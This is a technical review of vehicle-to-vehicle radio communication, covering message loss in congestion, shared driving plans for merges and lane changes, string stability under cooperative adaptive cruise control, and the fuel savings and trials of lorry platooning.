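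Dense traffic can cause losses even where the signal is strong, because the channel fills up. *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (2026) simulated six levels of traffic with a clear line of sight. At short range, where weak signals can't explain the losses, more than 90% of messages arrived in the lightest traffic, which meets the threshold in SAE's safety requirements. In heavier traffic, that share fell to about 85%, and to about 62% when each message carried a larger signature designed to resist quantum computers.

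*Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026) used recordings of real vehicles on highways and at junctions instead of simulated traffic, and assumed that every moving vehicle had a radio. It found status messages feasible at that scale and warned that simulated traffic may overstate radio congestion.

There is less field evidence from crowded roads. The US Department of Transportation tested LTE radios in 2021 and 2022 under difficult conditions such as congested channels, blocked paths and lost satellite signals. *Connected and Automated Vehicles Investment and Smart Infrastructure in Tennessee Part 3* (2023) describes set-ups with more than 250 units, and with DSRC devices running nearby to check for interference. The department's *LTE-V2X Analysis* still lists the summary of observations as forthcoming. *Simulated versus Field Test LTE V2X Per Performance*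 (Yılmaz, 2025) compared the field results with a simulator's. They agreed when units sent a message every 600 milliseconds or used congestion control. When units sent a message every 100 milliseconds, which puts the most load on the channel, the simulator's results sometimes fell outside the margin of error.

Under congestion control, cars send less when the channel is busy. Each radio measures the channel busy ratio, the share of time in which it detects a transmission, and waits longer between messages as the ratio rises. Gasco, Perrone and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-Hardware Multi-Instance Evaluation of ETSI DCC*, tested the European scheme in a laboratory. They used nine real radios to represent up to 24 vehicles, replayed data from a drive near Turin, and added other radio traffic until the channel was busy about 95% of the time.

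Congestion control had a visible effect once the load reached about 50%. A method that adjusts the pause smoothly was more stable than one that jumps between fixed settings, and it discarded far fewer messages at loads between 30% and 60%. Shared-object messages had to wait behind status messages, and the radios discarded any message that had waited longer than 600 milliseconds. All nine units sat close together, so the test couldn't include two senders that fail to detect each other.

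### What a lost message costs

Suppose the main-road car is travelling at 30 metres per second and sends ten messages a second, and the merging car misses three in a row. Just before the next message arrives, the merging car's latest information is 0.4 seconds old, and the main-road car has moved 12 metres since sending it.

That sounds alarming, but no sensible software would assume that the car had stayed where it was. The message included a speed, so the merging car can work out where the other car should be by now. The estimate is wrong only to the extent that the speed has changed. If the main-road car began to brake at a rate a just after its last message got through, then after a gap of t seconds the error is

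error = ½ × a × t²

If a car brakes hard at 6 metres per second squared, assuming that it kept a constant speed over a gap of 0.4 seconds puts its estimated position off by 0.48 metres. An ordinary satellite position fix can easily be off by more than that.

| Situation | Age of the information | Distance travelled | Error if braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message arrives | 0.1 s | 3 m | 0.03 m |
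| Three in a row lost | 0.4 s | 12 m | 0.48 m |
| One message every 600 ms | 0.6 s | 18 m | 1.08 m |
| Longest interval allowed in Europe | 1 s | 30 m | 3 m |

Deliberately limiting transmissions can therefore delay updates more than accidental message loss does. The European rules let congestion control lengthen the interval between messages to one second, even when a car's movement, turning or braking would otherwise trigger a message sooner. A car that brakes hard on a crowded road may have to wait before it can report the braking.

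The chance of losing three messages in a row depends on how losses cluster. If losses were independent, a link that delivers 90% of its messages would lose any given three in a row one time in a thousand, and a link that delivers 62% would do so one time in 18. Repeated message collisions in C-V2X make such runs more common than these figures, so the average delivery rate is an incomplete guide to safety.

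For a car following closely behind another, the more serious effect is that it receives the information about braking late. If it relied on the radio alone, it could travel 12 metres before starting to respond. A merging car instead needs to predict where the other car will be in four seconds. The error in that prediction grows with the square of the time, so a forecast ten times as long has a hundred times the error.

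In the merge, the driver slows at 1.5 metres per second squared. A 0.4-second gap between messages puts the merging car's estimate of the driver's position off by only 12 centimetres, while a four-second forecast that assumes constant speed is off by 12 metres. If that forecast starts from information that is 0.4 seconds old, its error rises to about 14.5 metres. A fresh message would also report the deceleration, which would remove most of the error if the driver kept slowing at the same rate, but the driver might equally release the brake or press it harder.

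Sending status messages more often would at most recover the extra 2.5 metres and show sooner that the driver had begun to slow. Only the optional path field could help with the other 12 metres.

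## How much does a shared plan improve on a prediction?

Knowing a car's planned path narrows down where it might be a few seconds from now. How much this helps depends on what the receiving car would otherwise have assumed, which differs a good deal between studies of shared plans.

### The reachable stretch

Suppose that the main-road car is doing 30 metres per second, and that its driver might do anything between braking at 4 metres per second squared and accelerating at 2. After t seconds, the distance between the rearmost and foremost positions it could have reached is

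width = ½ × (4 + 2) × t² = 3t²

After three seconds the car is between 72 and 99 metres down the road, a range of 27 metres. After five seconds it is between 100 and 175 metres away, a range of 75 metres. If the car broadcasts its path and stays within 1 metre of it, the range is 2 metres at both times.

A shared plan need not be a single path. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering*, describe a message that gives upper and lower limits on a car's speed and acceleration over a set period. In one of their examples, a car will stay between 29 and 32 metres per second for the next eight seconds, with its acceleration between −0.7 and 0.9 metres per second squared. If the main-road car sends those limits while doing 30 metres per second, the stretch shrinks as follows:

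| What the merging car knows | Stretch after 3 s | Stretch after 5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Current speed, and that the car may brake at 4 m/s² or accelerate at 2 m/s² | 27 m | 75 m |
| Current speed, and the limits in the message | 6 m | 12 m |
| A planned path, kept to within 1 m | 2 m | 2 m |

The limits provide most of the gain because they cap the speed. Once the car reaches the cap, the stretch grows by 3 metres every second instead of growing with the square of the time. Limits also suit a car with a human driver, because the car could estimate them from how that driver has behaved in similar traffic.

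If the merging car must stay 25 metres clear of the main-road car and knows only the stretch that car could reach, it must avoid 125 metres of lane at the five-second mark. Knowing the limits reduces this to 62 metres, and knowing the exact path reduces it to 52. Of those 52 metres, 50 are the safety margin on either side, which remains necessary whatever the main-road car shares about its future motion.

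The 75-metre figure is a worst case. The driver would have to be travelling at 144 km/h after five seconds to reach the front of that stretch, or at 36 km/h to be at the back. A good predictor assigns both a low probability, so a shared plan helps less if the car acts on probabilities than if it needs a guarantee.

### When a merge is provably safe

Wang and colleagues, who work at the University of Michigan and Toyota, use the guarantee. Their method, conflict analysis, marks out a conflict zone near the end of the slip road. A conflict occurs if both cars are in the zone at the same moment, even partly. The merging car may go first only if

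T₀ < T₁

where T₀ is the time it needs to clear the zone and T₁ is the earliest time at which the main-road car could enter it. The paper proves that when this condition holds, nothing the main-road car does within its limits can cause a conflict, and that when it fails, no such guarantee exists.

When the merging car has only status messages, it calculates T₁ by assuming that the main-road car will accelerate as hard as it physically can. When it also has the plan, it uses the highest acceleration and speed that the plan allows, and returns to the physical maximum after the plan ends. T₀ depends on whether software or a human is driving the merging car. An automated car uses the time of its quickest permitted merge, because software can carry that out reliably. For a human driver, the method uses the time of the slowest merge that the driver's past behaviour suggests.

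Suppose the main-road car is 150 metres short of the zone, travelling at 30 metres per second. It could arrive in 4.4 seconds if it accelerates at 2 metres per second squared. Under the limits in the message, it can't arrive in less than 4.8 seconds. An automated merging car that needs 4.6 seconds therefore has to wait if it has only status messages, but can go first if it has the limits.

The limits also rule out some merges. With them, the main-road car must arrive within 5.1 seconds, so a merging car that needs longer can't go first. Status messages alone could never rule out going first, because the main-road car might stop before reaching the zone. If the merging car needs between 4.8 and 5.1 seconds, the outcome still depends on what the main-road car does, and the rule is to yield. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2022) apply the same reasoning to three vehicles.

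The proof assumes a simplified setting in which cars move along their lanes, messages arrive instantly and every car stays within the limits it has sent. If a car breaks its limits, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Tests with real cars

Wang and colleagues tested the method at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track, with two ordinary cars, human drivers and commercial C-V2X radios. The merging car stood 30 metres before the conflict zone. The main-road car approached from 150 metres away at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), sending its status ten times a second and its limits once a second. A computer in the merging car beeped as soon as it could no longer guarantee a safe merge ahead of the other car.

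A later beep gives the merging driver longer to take the gap. The researchers compared each warning with the one that status messages alone would have produced:

| Main-road car | Warning with status only | Warning with status and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control at 30 mph | 2.7 s | 3.4 s |
| Human driver slowing down | 2.8 s | 5.0 s |

With status alone, the warnings came at nearly the same time whether or not the car was about to slow down, because the two cases look much alike. Adding the limits let the system tell them apart. In repeated runs with the car on cruise control, no merge that began before the warning led to a conflict. Some merges that began after it were also safe, so the system was still cautious.

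The gain was larger with the slowing driver, but that result is less realistic. The researchers took the limits from recordings of the same car repeating the same manoeuvre, so the message accurately described what the driver would do. In ordinary traffic, a car might have a record of how gently its driver usually slows for a merging car, but that record would not show whether the driver will slow this time. The cruise-control result applies more readily to ordinary traffic because the software has already set the speed.

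On public highways, the main problem was message size. In *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2023) found that a plan took 51 bytes when encoded as limits. The same plan took 431 to 1,231 bytes when encoded as a list of road segments that the car would occupy at set times, depending on how finely the researchers divided the time. They drove past a parked receiver on a rural and an urban highway in Michigan, and on both roads the larger messages got through less often as the distance grew.

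Li, Ma and colleagues, in *Optimized Cooperative Driving through Lightweight Vehicle Intention Sharing*, reduce the size of a plan by fitting a curve to the car's planned speed over the next five seconds and sending only the curve's coefficients. In tests with real vehicles, the following car planned and drove almost exactly as it did when it received the full plan.

Message loss affects shared plans less than it affects status messages, because one plan message covers many seconds. In the 2023 simulations, the merging car kept nearly all the benefit as long as about 40% of the plan messages arrived. The 2024 paper reported similar tolerance when only about 20% arrived, provided the sender repeated its plan ten times a second.

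The length of the plan made more difference. The 2024 paper simulated a merge from a stop sign onto a Michigan highway, using recorded driving. The warning came after 3.1 seconds with status alone, 4.3 seconds with a five-second plan and 5.2 seconds with a ten-second plan. The benefit levelled off at about 20 seconds, enough to cover the rest of the merge. But the simulation took its plans from the recording of what the car went on to do, so a longer plan could only help. In real traffic, a car is more likely to depart from a longer plan.

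Other track tests provide less evidence of how much a shared plan helps in a merge. FHWA (2025), a Federal Highway Administration report, describes a closed-track trial in which up to five vehicles with advanced driver assistance performed cooperative merges and other manoeuvres. The trial demonstrated that such manoeuvres are viable on different types of vehicle. Toyota Motor North America's *Benefits of Intent-sharing for platooning* (2025) compared shared plans with an existing form of automatic car-following, at a gap of 0.7 seconds behind a virtual lead vehicle. With shared plans, the power drawn fell from 78.6 to 62.1 kilowatts. This is the company's own result from one set-up, and it concerns smoothness more than who goes first.

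### Lane changes on a simulated highway

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues measured the gain across a whole stream of traffic in a study presented in October 2025. They simulated a 5-kilometre highway with three lanes in each direction. Cars made up 80% of the vehicles and had an average desired speed of 120 km/h. The rest were lorries with a desired speed of 80 km/h.

A vehicle in the simulation asks another for help with a lane change when two conditions hold:

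1. The lane change would benefit it within the next five seconds, but a vehicle in the next lane is in the way.
2. The change would be safe and efficient if that vehicle slowed at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then held its speed.

Checking either condition requires a forecast. If the other vehicle agrees, the first one tries to change lane. The attempt fails if it takes over three seconds longer than estimated, or if the vehicle gives up because traffic has not developed as expected. Hardly any attempts failed at the request stage, so nearly all failures came from wrong forecasts.

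In the baseline version, each vehicle assumes that its nearest neighbours will hold their current speed. Assuming constant acceleration instead gave similar results. In the other version, each vehicle knows the plans of the vehicles around it. The researchers ran both versions on a clear road and on one where a stationary vehicle blocked the right-hand lane.

| Road | Vehicles per km per lane | Success rate, constant speed | Success rate, shared plans | Successes per vehicle per hour | Failures per vehicle per hour |
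|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 15 | 57.3% | 85.2% | 4.1 → 4.4 | 3.1 → 0.7 |
| Clear | 25 | 41.0% | 79.1% | 5.1 → 6.2 | 5.2 → 1.6 |
| Blocked lane | 15 | 55.3% | 84.6% | 4.4 → 5.3 | 3.6 → 1.0 |
| Blocked lane | 25 | 47.3% | 78.9% | 4.5 → 6.0 | 5.0 → 1.6 |

On the clear road in lighter traffic, sharing plans increased completed lane changes by only 7% but cut failed attempts by 77% (last two columns). The higher success rate there came mostly from vehicles no longer making requests for help that would have failed. In heavier traffic, completed changes rose more, by 22%. Avoiding failures is still useful, because another driver or passenger may already have felt the braking by the time an attempt fails. Successful lane changes also happened closer to the intended moment when vehicles shared plans.

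### How far to trust the simulation

The baseline, a constant-speed forecast, is crude. On a highway where lorries do 80 km/h and car drivers want to do 120, a car closing on a lorry will soon have to slow down or change lane, but the baseline predicts that it will drive straight through the lorry. Even a modest predictor trained on recorded traffic would learn that such a car slows down or changes lane, so it would presumably avoid some of the failures that a shared plan avoids.

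The shared-plan version also considers every vehicle up to 500 metres ahead, whereas the baseline considers only the ego vehicle's nearest neighbours. Part of the improvement may therefore come from looking further along the road rather than from sharing plans, and status messages or shared sensor data could also make that possible.

The shared plans are also unusually accurate because the simulation computes them with the same movement model that drives the vehicles. They predict lane changes and braking almost perfectly. The paper describes exact knowledge of every trajectory as an upper bound, and the simulated plans come close to that bound within the 500-metre limit. A real car would compute its plan from what it could sense and would not know what its neighbours were about to do.

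Even so, between 15% and 21% of attempts failed. The researchers attribute most of these failures to events more than 500 metres ahead, such as a vehicle braking, whose effects travelled back through the traffic. In dense traffic, about one attempt in five failed even with near-perfect plans, so real plans will probably lead to more failures.

Every vehicle in the simulation is connected, and only one coordinated lane change is allowed within any 500 metres, so requests never overlap. The failures are late or abandoned lane changes, not crashes, so the study can support a claim about smoother traffic but not one about safety. Sergei Avedisov and Onur Altintas of Toyota co-wrote both this study and the one on the track tests. Outside that group, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2018) had already found in simulation, in *Improving efficiency of autonomous vehicles via V2V communication*, that cars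 which communicate their intentions drive at steadier speeds and lose less time.

### A stronger opponent

None of these studies compares a shared plan with a modern learned predictor in the same traffic, which is the comparison that would settle the matter. The benchmark results suggest a smaller gain than the simulation does. In Argoverse 2's city driving, the most likely prediction in the Knoche paper ended about 4 metres from the true position after six seconds. If a vehicle kept to its shared plan within 1 metre, the plan would remove about 3 metres of that error on average. That is useful, but far less than the 73 metres that the worst-case calculation removes. A plan could help much more in the minority of scenes where predictors are badly wrong.

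Grasselli, Porrello and Grazia (2025), in *CAMNet*, trained a neural network to forecast vehicles' paths from European status messages and report that such messages can support prediction. A network like this would be a fairer baseline for shared plans than constant-speed prediction, since it would use the same radio without requiring any vehicle to send its plan.

A predictor can also use other vehicles' plans. In *SemAgent* (2025), neighbouring vehicles transmit information about their future paths, and the predictor uses it to forecast how everyone will move. *SemAgent* reports that this information improved accuracy, but that the error still grew as the forecast got longer. It attributes this growth to vehicles influencing one another, so that the ways the scene could develop multiply with each step.

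Some messages that look like plans are forecasts. In *Collaborative Trajectory Prediction via Late Fusion* (2026), each vehicle broadcasts its predictions of what the vehicles around it will do, and receivers match and combine these with their own. This could help a car predict the path of a vehicle it can't see, but that vehicle has not committed to following the predicted path.

According to *CoSel* (2026), most systems in which the whole driving process is trained around shared data have been tested only in open loop, meaning that researchers compare the system's output with a recording and the other vehicles do not react. These tests can show whether a shared plan made a forecast more accurate, but not what happens when the receiver changes course because of the plan and the sender then changes its plan in response.

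### Plans that depend on each other

The main-road car's planner has to assume something about the merging car before it can choose a path. Call that assumption X̂ and the resulting plan Ŷ. The main-road car broadcasts Ŷ, which is what it will do if the merging car does X̂. But the merging car is choosing between many paths, and for each path X it needs a forecast, p(Y | X), of what the main-road car will do. The broadcast covers only X̂, so for any other path the merging car still has to predict how the main-road car's plan will change.

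Two automated cars that exchange plans can keep changing those plans in response to each other. Suppose both update at the same moment, and each decides to go first if the other plans to yield and to yield if the other plans to go first. If they start with the same plan, both will switch at every update.

1. Both cars plan to go first, and both broadcast that plan.
2. Each receives the other's plan, finds a clash and changes its own plan to yielding.
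3. Each finds that the other now plans to yield, and changes back to going first.

The cycle can repeat until the cars run out of road. Either car going first would be a stable outcome, but nothing in the exchange selects which one does. In practice, the cars would rarely replan at the same moment, and whichever replanned first would break the tie. A right-of-way rule would also break it.

*CoLMIN* (2026), which uses language models to coordinate simulated vehicles, aims to prevent both collisions between cars whose intentions conflict and deadlocks between cars that yield too much. *Roadside-assisted Cooperative Planning using Future Path Sharing for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes a milder problem. When a car treats another's broadcast path as a fixed obstacle, it may slow down unnecessarily because the other car could easily have adjusted. In that system, the roadside equipment therefore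 computes a coordinated path for junctions.

Molina-Masegosa and colleagues see the same feedback as an advantage, because each vehicle uses its neighbours' plans to improve its own, then broadcasts the improved plan so they can improve theirs. This seems right for vehicles following one another in one lane, where influence runs mostly from front to back and each vehicle can settle its plan before the one behind depends on it. In a merge, each car's best move depends on the other's, so more rounds of messages may not bring their plans closer together.

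Conflict analysis avoids the loop by not relying on either car to react to the other. The merging car goes first only if nothing the main-road car could do within its stated limits would cause a conflict. If the main-road car treats those limits as a commitment, its plan no longer depends on what the merging car does. The drawback is that the merging car yields whenever it can't rule out a conflict, even if the main-road driver would have let it in.

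Asking the other car recovers some of that loss, but not much in the one case with figures. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2024) tested a right turn at Mcity in front of a car approaching at 30 miles per hour, in *Negotiation in Cooperative Maneuvering using Conflict Analysis*. With shared limits alone, the turning car had 7.5 seconds in which it could safely go first. A request and reply extended that to 8.1 seconds.

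Cooperative driving can still require prediction even when every vehicle is willing to cooperate. In *A Methodology of Cooperative Driving based on Microscopic Traffic Prediction*, Kerner, Klenov and colleagues (2024) assume that an automated car knows the position and speed of every vehicle near a junction and that all of them will cooperate. The software still has to simulate how the traffic will move to decide which vehicles' help it needs and what they should do. It repeats the calculation every second, so the prediction is updated as new information arrives. Simulating about 30 vehicles takes less than 5 milliseconds.

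### Plans that change or fail

A broadcast plan can become wrong as soon as the car has to react to something ahead. Suppose the main-road car has just announced that it will hold 30 metres per second when a lorry in front of it brakes, forcing it to brake at 4 metres per second squared. After about 0.7 seconds it is 1 metre off its plan, and if it sends its path about once a second, this could happen before the next routine broadcast. In an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared, it would be 1 metre off after half a second.

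Those first errors are small, but the merging car is in danger if it keeps following a path based on the old plan. If it meant to merge 25 metres behind the main-road car after five seconds, it was aiming for a point 125 metres down the road. If the main-road car keeps braking at 4 metres per second squared, it will be only 100 metres down the road by then, 25 metres behind that point instead of 25 metres ahead of it. The merging car has several seconds to respond, but only if the main-road car promptly broadcasts a new plan or the merging car's own sensors detect the braking.

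Cars can also fail to carry out plans that haven't changed. A loaded lorry may not accelerate uphill as its software assumed, or a wet road may lengthen a planned stop. In *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026), a car-following study that includes a real vehicle, the car in front sends its planned motion over the next few steps, so the car behind can keep using the latest plan it received if messages arrive late. This "converts communication freshness requirements into prediction-accuracy requirements", meaning that the car behind depends less on new data and more on the plan being accurate. A second version of the controller reads the time stamp on each message and leaves a bigger gap when the delay becomes severe.

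Whether a plan is honestly mistaken or deliberately false, an automated car that receives it can compare only the start of the plan with its current sensor measurements. To check the rest, it has to project those measurements into the future, which is itself a prediction, as Häfner and colleagues point out. The car therefore still needs a predictor, both to notice when a plan is no longer plausible and to take over when the plan runs out.

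## How closely can vehicles follow each other when they share data?

A car following another in its lane needs much less foresight than a car trying to merge. It has to match the car ahead, so it mainly needs to know what that car is doing now and will do in the next second or so. Following is therefore the best case for radio data, even when a person is driving the car ahead, because that car can transmit the driver's pedal command before its speed has changed much.

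### Ordinary adaptive cruise control

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) measures the distance to the car ahead and its speed, usually by radar, and adjusts the follower's speed to keep a set gap. Most systems hold a constant time gap, so the distance grows with speed:

desired distance = d + h × v

Here d is the distance at standstill, h is the time gap and v is the follower's speed. At 30 metres per second, with a time gap of 1.4 seconds and a standstill distance of 2 metres, the desired distance is 44 metres.

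Darbha, Konduri and Pagilla (2018), in *Benefits of V2V Communication for Autonomous and Connected Vehicles*, analyse a simple controller of this type. The acceleration u that it requests is

u = k_p × (actual distance − desired distance) + k_v × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

The constants k_p and k_v determine how strongly the car responds to a wrong distance and to a difference in speed.

### String stability

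When the first car in a line slows down, a follower that reacts late has to brake harder than the car ahead to restore its gap. If every car does this, light braking at the front can become a near stop further back. *Advancing vehicle-to-vehicle communication in a convoy* calls this the "slinky effect". A line of cars is string-stable if disturbances do not grow as they pass backward.

The exact condition concerns the spacing error, the difference between the actual and the desired distance. Any disturbance is a mixture of slow and fast oscillations. At each frequency ω, the controller multiplies the error of the car ahead by a factor |H(ω)|:

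error of car i = |H(ω)| × error of car i − 1

The line is string-stable if |H(ω)|, the factor by which an error is multiplied from one car to the next, is at most 1 at every frequency. At a frequency where the factor is 1.1, a 1-metre error becomes 2.6 metres after ten cars.

### Why lag sets a minimum gap

Engines and brakes take time to deliver the acceleration the controller requests. Engineers describe this delay with a lag τ, roughly the time needed to reach two-thirds of a suddenly requested acceleration. Guo and Jia, in *Anticipative and Predictive Control of Automated Vehicles in Communication-Constrained Connected Mixed Traffic*, use 0.45 seconds for the engine and 0.1 seconds for the brakes.

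With lag included, the controller faces two conflicting requirements. To damp slow disturbances, it must respond strongly enough:

h × (2k_v + k_p h) ≥ 2

To avoid amplifying faster ones, it must not respond too strongly, because its corrections arrive late:

k_v + k_p h ≤ 1/(2τ)

The first requirement implies that k_v + k_p h is at least 1/h. Both can hold only if 1/h ≤ 1/(2τ), which means

h ≥ 2τ

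Some settings break the second requirement and are still stable, but they need a gap of at least 2τ too.

Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds data sent by the car ahead. In the simplest version the follower receives that car's acceleration and adds k_a times its value to u, with k_a between 0 and 1. The follower then starts braking along with the car ahead, before the distance has changed much, and has less left to correct. The response it needs falls to 1 − k_a of its former value, while the response that the lag allows falls only to 1 − k_a². The minimum gap becomes

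h ≥ 2τ/(1 + k_a)

This minimum approaches τ as k_a approaches 1, so the radio can almost halve the gap. For lorries with a lag of up to 0.5 seconds, the minimum falls from 1 second to just over 0.5 seconds, or from 30 metres to just over 15 metres at 30 metres per second. Darbha and colleagues also show that data from several vehicles ahead reduce the minimum further, to 0.25 seconds with three vehicles.

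Radio delay matters less than the delay in a car's machinery. Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, consider a follower that copies the acceleration of an identical car ahead after the radio delay. The follower needs extra distance of about its speed times the delay, or 1.2 metres at 30 metres per second with a delay of 0.04 seconds. The machinery is harder to improve, and *Parasitic actuation delay limits the minimum employable time headway* (2025) argues that its slow response still limits how close connected cars can get.

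### What shorter gaps do for a lane

If L is the length of a car and s the distance between cars at standstill, one lane carries

vehicles per hour = 3600 / (h + (L + s)/v)

The denominator is the time between one front bumper passing a point and the next. For L + s = 7 metres:

| Time gap | Vehicles per hour at 30 m/s | Vehicles per hour at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 s | 2,200 | 1,710 |
| 1.0 s | 2,920 | 2,120 |
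| 0.6 s | 4,320 | 2,770 |

Cutting the time gap between cars from 1.4 to 0.6 seconds nearly doubles a lane's capacity at highway speed. At 10 metres per second the gain is about 60%, because each car takes longer to pass a given point, so the gap is a smaller share of the total time.

These figures are upper limits. They assume that every car has a radio, that nobody changes lanes and that no slower vehicle interrupts the flow. Such short gaps also leave little room for the merging car. With a 0.6-second gap, the cars are 20 metres apart at 30 metres per second. A 5-metre car that moved into the middle of that gap would have 7.5 metres in front and behind, or a quarter of a second each way, so the cars in the line would have to widen the gap first.

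### Tests with cars

*Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) tested the ACC of seven 2018 models from two carmakers. The cars each followed a lead car through set speed changes, covering more than 1,200 miles in total. The researchers fitted a model like the controller above to each car's recorded behaviour. All seven were string-unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings.

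The fitted values suggest this happened partly because the cars responded too gently. The quantity h × (2k_v + k_p h) has to be at least 2, but it is between 0.3 and 0.9 for every car and setting. A gentle response may be comfortable for the people inside, but it passes the disturbance on to the car behind. Carmakers could correct this without radio, though only at gaps long enough to allow for delays in sensing and actuation.

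Gunter and colleagues then put seven identical cars behind a lead car that slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour. Each follower slowed more than the one ahead. The last fell below 25 miles per hour, where its ACC switches off, and its driver had to take over. At least for this car, the fitted model underestimated the drop in speed. The researchers add that ACC might still amplify disturbances less than human drivers do. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (2025), which reviews later experiments, also reports instability in commercial systems, but finds that longer gaps help.

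Cooperative systems have achieved shorter gaps on the road. Massow and colleagues list tests in which identical cars followed each other at 0.7 seconds with a simple controller and at 0.25 seconds with one that compensates for delay. Cars of different types followed at 0.3 seconds. *An Energy-Efficient Lyapunov-Based Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Controller for Electric Vehicles* (2026) reports that a simulated line of electric cars was stable at 0.5 seconds but not at 0.2.

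Massow and colleagues tested an even shorter gap at low speed. They wanted to get more cars through a green light by having them keep their standstill spacing as they pull away. They fitted a controller to a 2013 diesel Mercedes, using its factory radar and a radio that received the speed, acceleration and requested acceleration of the car ahead. On a former Berlin airfield, the diesel followed a hybrid Mercedes at up to 30 km/h and a distance of 2.95 metres. In the most precise version, the spacing stayed within about 10 centimetres of the target. No critical situation occurred in several hundred runs.

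Darbha and colleagues note that a line of cars keeping a constant distance is always string-unstable, meaning that disturbances grow as they pass down the line, if each car has data only from a limited number of cars ahead. In the Berlin tests, the most precise follower accelerated 7.6% harder than its leader to make up for its late start. If each car did the same behind a leader accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the line could have only seven cars, including the leader, before the last exceeded 3.3, which the researchers take as the limit of normal driving. Letting the gap stretch slightly during acceleration raised the estimated maximum to 11 cars. With a different lead car, a petrol Mercedes, the overshoot was 10% to 16%, which would limit the line to between four and six cars. All these lengths are extrapolated from tests with one follower.

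A line of cars can limit its length without a central organiser. Each car transmits its place in the line, and a car beyond the limit switches to an ordinary time gap, which starts a new line.

### Hard braking

Vehicles in a stable line can still collide if they brake at different rates. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 20 metres apart. If the first brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 56 metres. If the second can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, it needs 75 metres, even if it starts braking at the same instant. The difference takes up 19 of the 20 metres between them, leaving about 1 metre to cover any delay.

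Radio communication can remove most of the reaction time, but it can't make a vehicle with worn tyres brake harder. Massow and colleagues accept that differences in braking ability set the lower limit on spacing in real traffic. They braked at only 4 metres per second squared, and at a longer following distance, so they did not test this limit.

### Lorries in platoons

Following closely also saves fuel, because a lorry uses less in the slipstream of another vehicle. A platoon is a line of lorries that follow one another closely using a radio link. In a 2016 European demonstration, described in AIChE's *Truck Platooning Convoys Make First Trip Across Europe, Saving Diesel Fuel* (2016), three Scania lorries, each with a driver, drove more than 2,000 kilometres to Rotterdam. The lead lorry controlled the braking and acceleration of the others, which followed 30 to 40 feet (9 to 12 metres) behind.

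The review *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) reports fuel savings of 4% to 15% for two lorries, depending on the distance and the load. In one estimate it cites, lorries save 6.4% while platooning but 4% overall, because they can platoon for only part of a trip. Fuel makes up 25% to 40% of the cost of long-distance haulage, so the total cost falls by 1% to 2%.

Daimler, the German lorry maker, reported a smaller saving. According to Commercial Motor's *Daimler to pull plug on truck platooning*, Daimler's truck chief, Martin Daum, put it at 4% in perfect conditions with lorries 15 metres apart. Terrain and traffic allow those conditions only 20% of the time, which reduces the saving to about 1%. Daimler had spent an estimated €50 million on trials. In a 2019 statement quoted in Automotive World's *Could truck platooning be back on the table*, Daimler said that lorries also lose some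 of the saving whenever they have to accelerate to reconnect.

Peloton, an American platooning company, disagreed. In CCJ's *Don’t count truck platooning out just yet*, the company's chief executive claimed "excellent fuel savings, high utilization and a perfect safety record" with large customers. Peloton shut down in 2021, according to SAE International's *Platooning still promising for trucking* (2022).

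Much of this disagreement is about how often lorries can stay linked, and the trials give very different answers:

- In Ohio, according to *Rural ADS Project Update*, two lorries run by EASE Logistics covered nearly 44,000 miles, about a quarter of them in platooning mode. The company estimated a fuel saving of about 10%, but nobody collected official fuel data.
- *Cooperative Truck Platooning on Canadian Public Roads during a Winter Season* reports that lorries stayed linked 60.7% of the time on average. But their gaps were 3 to 5 seconds, longer than those of ordinary ACC. The following lorry used 5.8% less fuel on flat roads and 10.7% more on hills. When other vehicles cut in and out, it used 20.6% more than the lead lorry. The lorries weighed anything from 16 to 39 tons, so differences in load may account for some of this.
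- Since April 2025, EASE has run a platoon on Interstate 70 between Columbus and Indianapolis. DriveOhio (2025), the state's office for new transport technology, counted more than 2,700 platooning miles and nearly 50 deliveries in the first three months. It reports better fuel efficiency for the following lorry.

The leader also saves less than the follower. *Information Design for Behaviorally Stable Platooning* (2026) assumes savings of 4% for the leader and 8% for the follower, rounded from published tests. CCJ doubts that anyone would want to lead unless one company owned both lorries, as EASE does. *Improving Compatibility of Truck Platooning With Existing Infrastructure* (2026) warns that a long platoon on a two-lane road is dangerous for drivers who have to overtake it in the oncoming lane.

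Daimler turned to highly automated lorries instead, and much of the industry's effort now goes into them too. EASE itself uses two driverless electric lorries without cabs between its sites in Marysville, Ohio, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Einride Driverless Electric Trucks Begin Daily Freight Operations in Ohio* (2026). Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Kodiak, another developer, plans to remove the safety observer from its lorries on that route by the end of 2026. A driverless lorry saves the driver's wage on every mile, even when it has no other lorry to follow.

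### When the link drops

A following vehicle that loses its radio link has to rely on ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC), which may not be able to hold the same gap steadily. With an engine lag of 0.45 seconds, a gap of 0.6 seconds can be stable with the link, but the minimum without it is 0.9 seconds. Darbha and colleagues mention a platoon of three lorries that became string-unstable without communication at a gap of about 0.35 seconds.

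During a short interruption, the follower can keep using the last shared plan it received. Guo and Jia extend plan sharing to human drivers. The car ahead uses a model of its driver's past behaviour to predict what the driver will do over the next several seconds, and transmits that prediction. In tests with people in a driving simulator, the scheme worked best with the most accurate of four predictors. The follower must still use its radar to detect anything the prediction misses.

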